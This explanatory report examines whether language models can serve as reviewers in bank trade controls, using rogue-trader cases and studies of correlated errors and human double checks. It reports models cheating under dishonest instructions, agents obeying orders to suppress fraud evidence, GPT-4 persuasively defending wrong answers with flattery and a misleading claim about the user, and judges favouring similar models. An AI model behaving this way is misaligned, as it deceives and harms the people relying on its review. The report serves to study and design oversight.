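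*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. The 60% describes which mistake two models make once both are wrong, so it is not a value of *r*. But it matters when one model reviews another's work, because a reviewer that would have given the same wrong answer has no reason to correct it. Each model used as a judge also overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from the same company.

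*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that nine judge models gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own. The correlation between similarity and marks averaged 0.84. Some of that correlation is legitimate, because models similar to a good judge also tend to be more accurate. After the researchers adjusted for accuracy, the correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65 but remained statistically significant for every judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Llama scored 51% on a multiple-choice version of the test and the smaller Qwen model only 41%.

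Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) later measured *r* directly on newer models in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*. They had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 pick the better of two responses in 400 pairs with known answers. Each model was right 91–93% of the time, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. If each model is wrong on 8% of pairs, the formula predicts that two of them will both be wrong on about 4.8%, compared with 0.6% if their errors were independent.

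Buying the second model from a different company would not have helped much. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different providers and 0.40 among three of Google's Gemini models. The correlation between a leading model and a small open one was only 0.07, but the small models were right about two thirds of the time, so they would raise many false alarms.

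Human reviewers share mistakes too, though perhaps fewer than models do. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven developers on whether one sentence follows from another. The nine provided about as much information as two independent voters, and when they all agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Asking them to reason step by step made their errors more alike. Kohli estimated that panels of people would be about twice as independent, but the estimate came from pooled survey answers, and colleagues at a bank talk to each other and rely on each other's checks. Société Générale's accountants did so when they accepted the Middle Office's confirmation of the Baader trades.

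A second model can still be useful. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts written by an AI model. Two separate reviews by that same model found 42.7% of the errors. One review by that model and one by another developer's model found 56.7%, so together they still missed more than 40%. This combination was not significantly better than two reviews by the other developer's model, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one.

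### Risk sign-off: what a refusal is worth

A reviewer in risk sign-off may have to refuse a desk that badly wants approval. If the reviewer is a model, the desk could get around the refusal without answering the objection.

The simplest way to get a bad request past a model reviewer is to ask again. If the model refuses a bad request 80% of the time, and each attempt is independent, a trader who submits it five times has a 67% chance of getting at least one approval (1 − 0.8^5). A human risk officer would remember the first four attempts. A bank can solve this problem by logging every request and making a refusal final until someone provides new evidence.

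Managers could also change the reviewer instead of answering its objections. They could rewrite its instructions, raise the amount at which it objects, or replace it with a newer version, and each change might have a respectable reason. JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office, for example, got back under its VaR limit partly by switching to a new risk model.

Finally, the managers could fail to act on a warning. On October 24, 2007, Société Générale's market risk staff reported that Kerviel's desk had exceeded its €125 million limit by €10 million. They attached a file that traced the breach to overnight positions in three companies' shares, including €16 million in Deutsche Bank. Kerviel himself replied and confirmed the breach. His manager did not investigate why he held the positions. A model could hardly have written a clearer warning, and its warning would have gone to the same people.

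A risk officer's signature carries some weight because the officer can lose a job or a reputation over it. Nobody can meaningfully fine or dismiss a model, so a person has to take responsibility for its decisions. In its response to the FSB's draft on AI, the consultancy MSP Advisory complained that none of the 12 practices required a named individual to accept the risk that remains after a firm has applied its controls. As an alternative, it pointed to Britain's regime for senior managers, in which a named manager signs a statement of responsibilities. It also argued that a model's ability to write a plausible critique matters less than whether the model can keep disagreeing when the business pushes for agreement.

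But having something to lose can also keep people quiet. Allfirst's risk analyst did not take her concerns about Rusnak's exchange rates to senior management. A model has no career to risk, and the bank could program it to send every refusal to the board's risk committee, which is a more direct route to the board than most risk staff have. The committee might stop reading the refusals, though, if most of them were false alarms.

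### Desk supervision: one disposition on every desk

A supervisor has to judge traders as well as trades. Kerviel was reluctant to take vacation. The manager of his department formally raised the issue four times but accepted Kerviel's explanations, in which he repeatedly mentioned his father's death. Most people would find it hard to press a grieving colleague. An agreeable model would probably accept the same explanation on every desk where the bank used it.

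Suppose a false story fools one supervisor in five. At a bank with 50 desks and 50 independent supervisors, the story would work on about ten desks, and a trader couldn't be sure which. If one model supervised all 50 desks and had the same 20% chance of being fooled, the story would work either everywhere or nowhere. The average is still ten desks, but the bank now risks having no effective supervision against that story. A trader who got away with it once would also have good reason to try it again after moving to another desk.

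Using a mixture of models might not restore much variety. In a simulation by Kim and colleagues, 20 employers each chose a language model at random to rank job applicants, then interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews. If each employer had ranked applicants at random, the figure would have been about 0.3% (0.75^20). Some of the applicants who got no interviews were presumably weak, so not all of the agreement was error.

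Letting several models vote on each case has a similar problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a legal question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time, on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

MSP Advisory warned that if most banks check their AI systems with tools built on the same few models, they will all miss the same faults at once. It said the three lines of defense have the same weakness if each relies on a similar model.

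### A supervisor that follows instructions

A model also takes instructions from the managers who deploy it, some of whom may not want it to look too closely. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) compared how people and models respond to dishonest instructions. They used a game in which players see a die roll in private and earn more by reporting a higher number. In one study, 390 people wrote instructions for someone else to report the rolls. Another 975 people and several language models then followed those instructions.

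When the instructions called for full cheating, about half of the people reported honestly, even though they had a financial incentive to comply. The models (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) overwhelmingly cheated. Safeguards usually did not eliminate the cheating. The most effective one was a forceful ban on the specific kind of cheating, but a bank would have trouble writing such a ban for every trick a manager or trader might think of.

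The way people gave instructions also mattered. About 95% were honest when they reported their own rolls, but only about 15% chose full accuracy when they could set a machine's goal on a dial running from accuracy to profit. With the dial, they didn't have to tell the machine to lie. Similarly, a trading manager could tell a model to keep the number of open breaks low without telling it to believe the traders.

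Later evidence is more encouraging for some models. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) describes tests that instructed AI agents to suppress evidence of fraud and violence to protect a company's profits. The agents obeyed in most runs, but OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4 always refused. Claude 3.5 Sonnet cheated for a few cents in the first experiment but refused to conceal serious crimes in the second. Perhaps it refuses only when a request is obviously wrong, and a request to close a break because the paperwork is coming on Thursday doesn't look wrong.

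### What a model might do better

The human reviewers in these cases often had reasons to go along with the traders, such as hopes of a front-office job at UBS or the threat of job cuts at Allfirst. A model has no bonus or hope of promotion, but whether that makes it more willing to object needs testing. The closest test so far is the die-roll experiment, which suggests it does not. The models obeyed even though they had nothing to gain, whereas people often refused despite standing to gain by obeying. Those models are now old, and the newer ones that refused to suppress evidence may also be better at resisting a trader.

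Models also don't get tired, and fatigue and overwork were problems at Société Générale. Trading volumes in Kerviel's part of the bank doubled in 12 months, and the Middle Office was short of staff throughout 2007. On January 16, 2008, agent 7 handed the question of the eight trades to a manager because of a heavy workload. A model could have examined all of Kerviel's trades the same day. But nobody appears to have published a test of whether a model's catch rate stays steady over thousands of similar breaks, most of them innocent.

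A shared model is risky because it is the same on every desk, but that would also make it easier to correct. After its 2008 review, UBS spent more than two years trying to get its staff to challenge traders, with little success. If a bank discovered that its model accepted a certain excuse, it could change the model on every desk at once, then have it recheck every break it had closed on that excuse. This too is a reasonable expectation, but it has not been tested.

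A model's most promising advantage is that it could read all 74 alerts about Kerviel together. By the end of April 2007, the bank's staff had raised 20 of them through seven different controls, and inspectors later linked 11 of those 20 directly to the fraud. At the end of March, Kerviel's hidden futures position was only about a ninth of what it would be the following January. A model could have traced the trades with missing counterparties, breaks with Click Options and jumps in account balances to the same trader. It could also have compared the explanations he gave different departments, which simply counting alerts would not do.

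Some of the later alerts should have stood out on their own. In July 2007 the operations staff found a trade with a face value of €7 billion, 56 times the desk's net position limit, booked to a placeholder counterparty. A model that compared every trade with the desk's limit would have flagged it, but a much simpler program would have too.

The inspectors already knew whose alerts to collect. A model in 2007 would have had to pick out Kerviel's alerts from those about every other trader, and then someone would have had to doubt his answers. No published experiment has tested a model on this task. The 74 alerts would make a poor test if a bank used them unaltered, because the inspectors' report has been public since 2008 and current models may have learned the outcome from their training data.

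## What happens to the human who still signs?

A bank that doesn't fully trust a model's review can have an employee sign after it. Goldman Sachs keeps people in its process, and under FINRA's rule a registered principal remains responsible for a review even if software does much of the work. But a human signature may not make the review safer. Hospitals have had one person check another's work for decades, and researchers who measured the benefit often found little.

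### A second nurse at the bedside

In many hospitals a second nurse must check certain drugs before the first nurse gives them to a patient. In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, Westbrook and colleagues (2021) observed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients in a children's hospital. They counted a double check as primed if one nurse shared information that could influence the other. A reviewer who didn't know how the nurses had checked each dose then looked for errors by comparing the observations with the patients' records.

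Hospital policy required a double check for 3,563 of the doses. The nurses nearly always did one, but only 36 of the checks (1%) were independent, while 3,296 (92.5%) were primed. The odds of an error were 11% lower with a double check, a difference that could be due to chance. The comparison is imprecise because only 231 of these doses had no double check or an incomplete one. The 36 independent checks were too few to show how well independent checking works.

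The check was optional for the other 1,577 doses, and nurses chose to do one for 416 of them. For those doses, the odds of an error were 29% lower and the potential harm was smaller. A nurse who asks for a check may be unsure about a calculation, which gives both nurses a reason to concentrate. Nobody assigned the checks at random, so the difference may also arise because more careful nurses ask more often. Either way, a bank can't count on the same benefit against fraud, because a rogue trader won't ask a colleague to look more closely.

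Other studies disagree. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama, Maddox and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 13 studies and found insufficient evidence that two checkers do better than one. Of the three good-quality studies, it counted one that linked double checks to significantly fewer errors, while NursingCenter (2019) counted two. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, an American safety organization, argued in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers From Using Them* that hospitals should keep using independent checks, but judiciously. That is fair, since only three of the 13 studies reported anything about the difference between independent and primed checks.

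Even when double checks prevent errors, they may take a lot of nursing time. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites an older comparison that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 doses with double checks and 2.98 with single checks. In the children's hospital, a double check took 6.4 minutes on average, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses. If both figures applied to the same ward, nurses would spend about 124 hours on double checks for each error they prevented. That time would be well worth spending to prevent a fatal overdose, but not to prevent most small mistakes.

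Nurses may also sign without doing the whole check. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a hospital simulation with planted errors, the typical participant did only one of the seven steps in a double check. Fewer than half checked the dosage, the step they did most often.

### A second signer who shares the profit

Nurses want the patient to receive the right dose, but the second person to sign at a bank may benefit from approving something that should not go ahead. *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* (Schikora, 2011) tested this conflict of interest with 192 participants in Munich.

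Some participants played clients, who could send up to 12 units of money to an official. Schikora tripled whatever they sent. An official who accepted the money could spend 4 units to do the client a favor worth 16. The favor cost the public 24 units, which came out of other participants' earnings or a donation to Doctors Without Borders. The instructions never mentioned bribery, and each group played ten rounds.

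In some groups, two officials had to agree. Each first chose alone. If they disagreed, they saw each other's choice and chose again. If they still disagreed, they had a minute to exchange messages. Without agreement after that, the corrupt deal failed, so either official could veto it.

| Officials deciding | What each official received | Deals that ended in corruption |
|---|---|---|
| One | The whole tripled bribe | 25% |
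| Two | The whole tripled bribe | 47% |
| Two | Half the tripled bribe | 42% |

Adding a second official made corruption much more common. If the two had decided independently and each would agree to a quarter of the deals, both would have agreed to only about 6%. In the version with full bribes, the officials disagreed at first on about 32% of deals, but the one who objected usually gave up the veto, and 73% of those deals ended in corruption. Most of the messages argued for continuing a profitable relationship, and only about 12% mentioned the harm to others.

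The experiment had only 28 pairs of officials, and nobody could catch or punish them. Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch (2019), in *Do two bribe less than one?*, got a different result when they put the second decision-maker on the briber's side. Adding that person made no difference when people played once but reduced bribes when they played repeatedly. A second approver can therefore help, but the effect depends on the situation.

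Someone who can report a bribe seems a more useful check on bribery than someone who must take part in it. In *The behavioural foundations of international anti-bribery laws*, Alysandratos, Barr and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 2,506 people in nine countries. Bribery fell substantially when a monitor might detect, report and penalize it, because participants expected the monitor to expose them. In a bank, a desk head whose bonus depends on the desk's profits is closer to Schikora's second official, while an operations employee who can report to someone outside the business is closer to the monitor.

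Checking people's work can also make them think less of the checker. Karg, Kim and colleagues (2022) gave participants a chance to cheat for money by misreporting their performance to a leader, who could check the report. Participants rated leaders who checked less often as more moral, trustworthy and competent, and trusted them with more money in a later game. In a second study, the effect appeared when the cheating also benefited the leader, but not when it was at the leader's expense.

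An employee can reject a model's work without worrying about offending the model. But if the model has approved a trader's explanation, rejecting it may still offend the trader, and the employee also has to explain why they disagree with the model.

### Doctors who saw the model's answer

People may rely too much on a machine's output even when they have nothing to gain from doing so. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed studies from aviation, medicine and the military in 2010 and explained this as a problem of attention. People doing several tasks pay less attention to the one a machine seems to be handling well.

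Medicine offers better evidence on this than banking, because researchers can compare doctors' decisions with known correct answers. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians answered 16 questions each. They first answered alone, then saw an answer from a system built on Llama 4 Scout, an open model, with its cited sources, and could change their answers.

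The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones, so the benefit was much larger than the harm. But a bank needs to know what happened when the model was wrong, which can be calculated from the published counts.

| | Model right (644 decisions) | Model wrong (92 decisions) |
|---|---|---|
| Physician right before seeing the model's answer | 473 (73%) | 48 (52%) |
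| Physician right afterwards | 577 (90%) | 31 (34%) |

If we treat the physicians as reviewers of the model, they ended with the right answer on about a third of the questions it got wrong and rejected about 10% of its correct answers. Before they saw the model's answers, they had been right on more than half of the questions it got wrong. The model alone was right 87.5% of the time, which was more accurate on average than giving the physicians the final say. But their final say also prevented 31 errors that nobody else would have caught.

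When the physician had been right and the model was wrong, physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought none of the model's cited sources supported its answer, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought at least one did. These numbers are small, and physicians already inclined to agree with the model may have judged its sources more generously. But the result is a warning for banks whose employees check a model's conclusions against the documents it cites, since a forged confirmation would seem to support the model's conclusion.

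These physicians had also recorded their own judgments first, which is a common remedy for overreliance. This didn't stop them from abandoning those judgments, though it made it possible to see which ones they abandoned.

The study had no control group, so some physicians might have improved just by thinking again. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarizes several randomized studies, which had mixed results. In one by Goh and colleagues, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well alone. In another, on managing patients' care, physicians with GPT-4 scored higher but took longer. A 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues found that AI improved diagnosis whether it gave its opinion before or after the physician, but physicians working with the AI did not reliably outperform the AI alone. When Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians deliberately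 biased AI recommendations, the clinicians' diagnoses became less accurate, even when the AI displayed a visual explanation.

A low rate of harm can be misleading if the model is rarely wrong. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomized trial of an image model in which wrong predictions led pathologists into error in only 0.2% of 5,264 observations. But the model was wrong in just 120 of those observations, and it misled the pathologists in 12 of the 120, or 10%. The pathologists still resisted wrong predictions much better than the dermatologists did, but 10% is the more useful figure for a bank. If one approval could hide a very large position, the bank has to know what its employees do when the model is wrong.

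Those occasions may also be too rare to hold anyone's attention. In American Banker's *Another potential AI problem*, Patrick Hall of George Washington University's business school explained that people stop concentrating when they check a system every day and find nothing wrong. A better model could therefore make its reviewer less attentive. When the consulting and software company Wolters Kluwer asked 230 US bank professionals which human factor most threatened their AI safeguards, 34% chose automation bias, the most common answer. The survey did not measure how often bank employees miss errors.

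### Consultants who questioned GPT-4

A conscientious reviewer might ask the model to defend its answer. Randazzo, Kellogg and colleagues studied what happened when consultants at Boston Consulting Group did this, as Walsh reports in *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users*. The consultants used GPT-4 to analyze a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. The study included 244 consultants, according to Stackpole (2026) in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*. The researchers closely examined 72 who tried to validate the model's output, and all 4,339 of their prompts.

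When the consultants asked GPT-4 to justify a recommendation or pointed out problems with it, GPT-4 tended to defend it. It first added more statistics and analysis. If they persisted, it apologized, flattered them and promised to be more careful, but still reached the same conclusion. After further questions, it combined more kinds of persuasion, including claims about its own credibility, detailed calculations and friendly language about working together. In one reply, it apologized for the confusion and suggested that the consultant had not supplied any financial data.

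GPT-4 kept its answer while sounding agreeable, whereas a sycophantic model would be expected to give in. A model could still be both too agreeable with a trader and too stubborn with a controller. Suppose it accepts a trader's claim that a confirmation is late because of a holiday. When a controller asks why it closed the break, it might produce a longer and more convincing version of the trader's story without new evidence.

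The researchers described how the model argued, but Walsh's account doesn't include the share of consultants who accepted a wrong answer because of those arguments. GPT-4 is an old model, and newer ones may be more likely to admit mistakes. Walsh's advice to check facts outside the chat still applies to any model.

### Citigroup's 711 warnings

An error at Citigroup in 2022 shows that a person's approval can mean little even when their screen displays the right information. No language model or second signer was involved, and the trader was not trying to deceive anyone. But like the human who signs last in many designs, the trader had to read what a computer had prepared and either confirm or cancel it.

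On the morning of May 2, a public holiday in Britain, the trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares. According to the FCA's notice of May 2024, the trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the field for their value. Each unit of the index was worth about $7,684, so this created a basket of orders worth $444 billion.

| Where the trader looked | What the screen displayed | What the trader did |
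|---|---|---|
| One field on the order screen | −58,000,000 | Continued |
| Warning box | 711 warnings, with the first 18 visible | Chose "Override soft warnings" |
| Final confirmation | A total of about $196 billion | Clicked "OK" |
| Separate risk system, 11 minutes later | A short position of $800 million, growing quickly | Found the error and canceled the orders |

The first screen misled the trader because a price feed was missing. The software used −1 as the price, so the value field showed minus 58 million. Other fields showed the correct total, but the trader checked only the one with the expected number. This was a primed check, and the trader was both the preparer and the reviewer.

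The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises large banks, counted 65 hard blocks, which a trader could not override, among the 711 warnings in the box. The others were soft blocks, and the trader could dismiss them all at once without scrolling down. Reading every warning might have been less useful than it sounds. The one about the whole basket, near the bottom of the list, said only that the software lacked the market data to find the total value.

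Clicking "OK" on the final confirmation is harder to excuse, because it showed a total more than 3,000 times what the trader intended. By then the trader had seen the expected number once and dismissed hundreds of warnings, and probably treated the confirmation as just another step in sending the order.

Other people had a chance to stop the orders. The team that usually monitored them was on leave, and the desk covering for it received 284 alerts about large orders within six seconds but didn't escalate them. Its staff called other desks and read the news to find out why European share prices were falling. A separate monitoring team, whose software filtered out most of the alerts, emailed the covering desk 20 minutes after the trader had canceled the orders and followed up four hours later.

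Automatic controls did much better, blocking $255 billion of the basket and suspending another $163 billion while the orders were being processed. Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader canceled the rest, and lost $48 million. A limit on the value of the whole basket would have prevented the entire error. Citigroup's New York desk had used such a limit since 2013, set at $4 billion by the time of the error, but the London desk had none. The bank added the same limit in London 11 days after the error.

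The trader discovered the mistake by looking at a different system. They expected a long position of $1.075 billion (one that gains when prices rise) but saw a large short position. This took no unusual skepticism, because the figure came from another source and could not be mistaken for the expected one.

Hard limits still depend on the people who can change them. The PRA found that equity derivatives traders changed a maximum order value in another Citigroup system 985 times between January 2020 and February 2021 without the required approval.

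### When the signature adds a check

A human signature adds a real check if the signer can learn something the model didn't know, has time to do so, and can stop the transaction. In the earlier thought experiment about the Baader trades, the model accepted Kerviel's forged term sheets. An employee who signed after that would have seen matching documents and a recommendation to approve, so even a suspicious employee might have signed. An employee whose job was to telephone the supposed counterparty would have discovered that the trades were false.

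Time is likely to be the biggest obstacle. An employee who reviews 50 breaks in an eight-hour day has almost ten minutes for each. If AI lets the same employee handle ten times as many, the top of the range that Goldman's Marco Argenti expects, that leaves 58 seconds for each. The nurses needed more than six minutes to double-check a single dose. Software might save some time by gathering the documents, but it can't make another bank answer the phone faster.

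Giving people enough time to check the model's work would reduce the savings that made the model attractive. Hall described a hypothetical agent that prepares loan documents in three minutes and leaves a person with 11 hours of verification. He thinks companies will be tempted to leave those hours out when they report how well the agent works, and eventually to remove the human. A bank could also keep the human but cut the verification time, so that the person signs the documents without having time to check them.

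The signer also needs a reason to object. If their pay depends on closing breaks quickly, or on the profits of the desk they are checking, the right to veto may achieve as little as it did for Schikora's officials.

A signature can be useful even if the signer catches few errors. It gives the bank a person who can explain the decision, and traders may behave better if they expect that person to investigate. But traders learn quickly, as Kerviel and Klein did, whether anyone investigates. The model's approval can also make the signer less careful, while the people who run the model assume the signer will catch its mistakes. Research on nurses' double checks describes a similar diffusion of responsibility.

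If the employee sees the same file as the model, with the model's approval already attached, and has a minute to agree, the signature only shifts blame to the employee. Rejecting an occasional case might be enough to avoid the FSB's warning about rubber-stamping, but the employee would still answer for a decision that the model had effectively made. The bank might also be blamed. After the Citigroup trader clicked "OK," the FCA and the PRA fined the firm a total of £61.6 million for failings in the controls that should have stopped the order.

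## Which redesigned controls could hold?

A second approval adds little if it only repeats the model's. To get a real check, a bank has to change what the reviewer sees, what the model may do, or who can stop the desk. This section assesses six such changes. Researchers in medicine, psychology and airport security have measured parts of some of them. The case for the rest comes mainly from working out what difference they would have made in past frauds, which is weaker evidence because anyone who designs a control after a fraud knows what to look for.

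### Evidence the preparer can't influence

Under the simplest redesign, nobody could close an alert on the trader's explanation alone. A clerk or model would need evidence from a source the trader can't influence, such as the counterparty, the exchange or an independent price service. An agreeable model would do less harm under this rule, because ordinary software can check whether a document came directly from the counterparty.

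Two of the alerts at Société Générale show the difference. In February 2007, back-office staff found that the bank's record of one of Kerviel's futures trades didn't match the clearing broker's. According to Société Générale, they accepted an email from the Middle Office saying that the trade would be canceled. In July, staff noticed that no term sheet had arrived for another of his trades. Both trades were fictitious, and the broker or the supposed counterparty could have told the staff that.

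The rule would fail if canceling a trade counted as clearing the alert, because Kerviel routinely canceled trades that attracted questions. Staff would have to ask the counterparty whether it had ever agreed to the canceled trade. They would also have to use contact details the bank already held, since a forged email can include a false phone number.

With those conditions, the rule would probably have stopped Kerviel, Rusnak and Adoboli much earlier. It could also have exposed Leeson and Klein if their banks had compared every trade with the exchange's records. It would have done little at JPMorgan, where the trades were real and the problem was their size and valuation.

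The main drawback is the time required. Exchanges can send records electronically, but a privately negotiated option may require a phone call to another time zone. A valuation adjustment has no counterparty, so control staff would have to recalculate it from independent prices.

### Recording the reviewer's judgment first

A reviewer could examine an item and record a decision and a reason before seeing the model's recommendation. This makes the human check independent of the model and lets the bank track how often its staff change their minds to agree with the model.

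The dermatology experiment by Chanda and colleagues suggests that having reviewers record their own answers first isn't enough, since the physicians did this and still gave up many correct answers. A stricter version would send every disagreement with the model to a third person instead of letting the reviewer reconsider. When the model was wrong, 48 of the physicians' first answers were correct, but only 31 of their final answers were. The stricter version would have sent all 48 to a third person.

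But the physicians also initially disagreed with the model on 171 decisions where it was right, so the third person would have received at least 219 of the 736 decisions, or about 30%. The first reviewer would also have to do a full review each time, which would remove most of the time saved by using a model. A bank might use the procedure only for large items and a random sample of small ones.

Having reviewers form their own judgment before seeing the result they are checking would have done little against forged documents, because that judgment would have rested on the same forgeries. It might have helped at UBS, where product controllers could have estimated the desk's profit from its recorded positions before looking at the $52 million it reported for the second quarter of 2011.

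### A model that can hold an item but not release it

A bank could let a model hold an item or send it to someone senior, but never approve it. A person would still have to approve every item, so the model's failure to object would not count toward approval.

Suppose the better of the two invented reviewers from the start of the report is a person and the other is a model. The person catches 80% of bad items and wrongly objects to 5% of good ones, while the model catches 25% and wrongly objects to 4%. If their mistakes are independent and 1% of items are bad, the results are as follows.

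| Arrangement | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Share of items a person reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 80% | 5% | 100% |
| Person reviews everything, and either can hold an item | 85% | 8.8% | 100% |
| Model releases what it approves, and the person reviews the rest | 20% | 0.2% | About 4% |

The last arrangement will tempt managers because it cuts the person's work by about 96%, but it lets through 80% of the bad items. Under the safer arrangement, the bank pays for a model and still needs all its reviewers. The gain could be smaller than five percentage points if the person and the model tend to miss the same items, or if the person becomes less careful because the model also checks the items.

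*Automation in airport security X-ray screening of cabin baggage* (Hättenschwiler, Sterchi and colleagues, 2018) reports a test of one part of this idea, an alarm that the reviewer can't dismiss. Screeners at two international airports used software that detects explosives. In one condition, they could clear the software's alarm on the screen, and in another, the software's decision was final. Screeners and software together detected explosives best when the software's decision was final, but there were slightly more false alarms.

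The benefit depended on the screeners' experience. Those with less than a year in the job became much better at finding both homemade bombs and bare explosives. Experienced screeners were already good at finding the bombs, so the software helped them only with bare explosives. The experiments support making a model's objections hard to dismiss, but a language model may not raise the right ones. A trader may also be able to argue with a language model, which a passenger can't do with an explosives detector.

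Some holds don't need a language model. According to the FSA, UBS's trade entry systems had no automatic filter for very large trades or for trades at prices away from the market. A program could have held both kinds until someone outside the desk had checked them. At Macquarie, by contrast, the auto-explain rules released Klein's trades every week.

Control staff usually see a trade too late for the bank to undo it, but they can still question the payments that follow. When Société Générale's futures back office was short of bonds for margin deposits, it made up the difference in cash. Only one of these cash payments exceeded €500 million in 2007, but Kerviel's trades led to five that large between January 1 and 18, 2008. The bank had set no alert threshold for these payments. A senior manager who was sent each of the five would have had five reasons to ask questions in less than three weeks.

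### Fifty needless objections a day

Holding more items creates more work. Suppose a reviewer checks 1,000 items a day, 10 of them bad, and wrongly objects to 5% of the 990 good ones. That produces about 50 wrong objections. If the reviewer also catches eight of the bad items, only about 14% of the 58 objections are correct.

If it takes 20 minutes to settle each objection with outside evidence, the day's objections require about 19 hours of work, or 2.4 full-time employees. Two of them would in effect spend the whole day confirming that trades were good. A single employee would have about eight minutes for each objection, which may not be long enough to reach another bank.

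The effect on attention may be worse. People who receive many false alarms may start ignoring alarms, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect (Huegli, 2021, *Automation Reliability, Human–Machine System Performance, and Operator Compliance*). *Human-automation interaction in a simulated cabin baggage screening task* (Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger, 2019) found this effect when false alarm rates were high. The share of alarms that were correct best explained how often screeners acted on them. They seemed to follow alarms about as often as the alarms were right, especially when the target was hard to see.

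If bank employees did the same, and couldn't tell good objections from bad ones at a glance, they would pursue about 14% of the objections, including only about one of the eight correct ones. Although the reviewer would catch 80% of bad items, the bank would stop only about 10%.

Cutting the false alarm rate from 5% to 1% would leave about 10 needless objections a day. If the reviewer still caught eight bad items, about 45% of the objections would be right. A bank could also close an alert automatically when a matching record arrives from the exchange, so staff never see it. Either change might protect staff attention better than hiring more people to read alerts.

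Real fraud is much rarer than 10 items in 1,000. With one bad item a day and the original 5% false alarm rate, fewer than 2% of objections would be correct.

### Planted items

People miss more targets when targets are rare. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes experiments in which either about 2% or 50% of images contained a target. At the lower rate, people were less willing to report a target, answered faster and looked at fewer objects. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets when at most 10% of images contain one.

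Airports have a partial remedy called threat image projection. Software inserts a recorded X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. A screener who reports the weapon learns immediately that it was a test. The airport also calculates each screener's hit rate, the share of planted weapons they detect. Under EU rules, a screener whose hit rate is too low must retrain and pass a test before returning to work (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*).

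A bank could do something similar by planting false trades or breaks among the real ones. After the UBS loss, FINMA suggested entering fictitious trades to test controls. Planted items might make reviewers more alert, and would let the bank measure what share the reviewers catch.

The evidence on alertness is mixed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested students who searched for a T or an O among similar letters. Each target appeared in 10% of the ordinary displays. The researchers mixed in 50 extra displays that always contained a target. In one experiment, 80% of the extra displays had one letter and 20% had the other. Detection of the letter added more often rose from 70.5% to 78.9%. Detection of the other rose from 66.9% to 69.9%, which could be due to chance.

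In another experiment, some students saw only one of the letters in the extra displays, and they got no better at finding the other. Eye tracking showed that students looked first at shapes resembling the letter the researchers planted most often, which helps explain the result. A bank that planted only trades with missing counterparties might make its staff better at noticing those but no better at noticing false valuation adjustments. False alarms stayed below 2% in the experiment, but finding a letter is much easier than judging a trader's explanation.

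Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, tested whether planted images could replace the second reader of a mammogram and got a less encouraging result. Volunteers searched for letters in one experiment and for blobs resembling tumors in another. Under one procedure, two people read every image. Under the other, one person read each image, and the time saved was used for planted images, which raised the share containing a target from 4% to 44%.

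With the more realistic images, the planted items increased both correct detections and false alarms. Chen and Howe found no convincing evidence that the readers had become better at telling targets from harmless shapes, and they advised against a clinical trial. Each experiment had only seven pairs of initial readers, which may have been too few to detect a modest improvement.

Still, the volunteers became more willing to object without any change in their personalities. A bank may be able to make ordinary employees more suspicious by changing how often they see a bad item, though they may also raise more needless objections. With a model, planted items would probably be useful mainly for measurement, since they won't change its behavior unless the bank uses the results to adjust it.

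### What 60 planted items can show

The manager in the earlier example couldn't tell the good reviewer from the poor one by counting only rejections. Ten planted items would usually be enough to tell them apart. A reviewer with an 80% catch rate has about a 97% chance of catching at least six of the ten, while one with a 25% catch rate has about a 2% chance.

Showing that a reviewer is very good takes more items. If the true miss rate is *m* and misses are independent, the chance of catching all 60 planted items is (1 − *m*)^60. At a miss rate of 5%, that chance is about 4.6%. A perfect score therefore lets the bank conclude, with 95% confidence, that the miss rate is below about 5%. The exact limit comes from setting the chance equal to 5%:

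*m* = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 4.9%

| Result | Miss rate is below this, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 caught out of 10 | 26% |
| 60 caught out of 60 | 4.9% |
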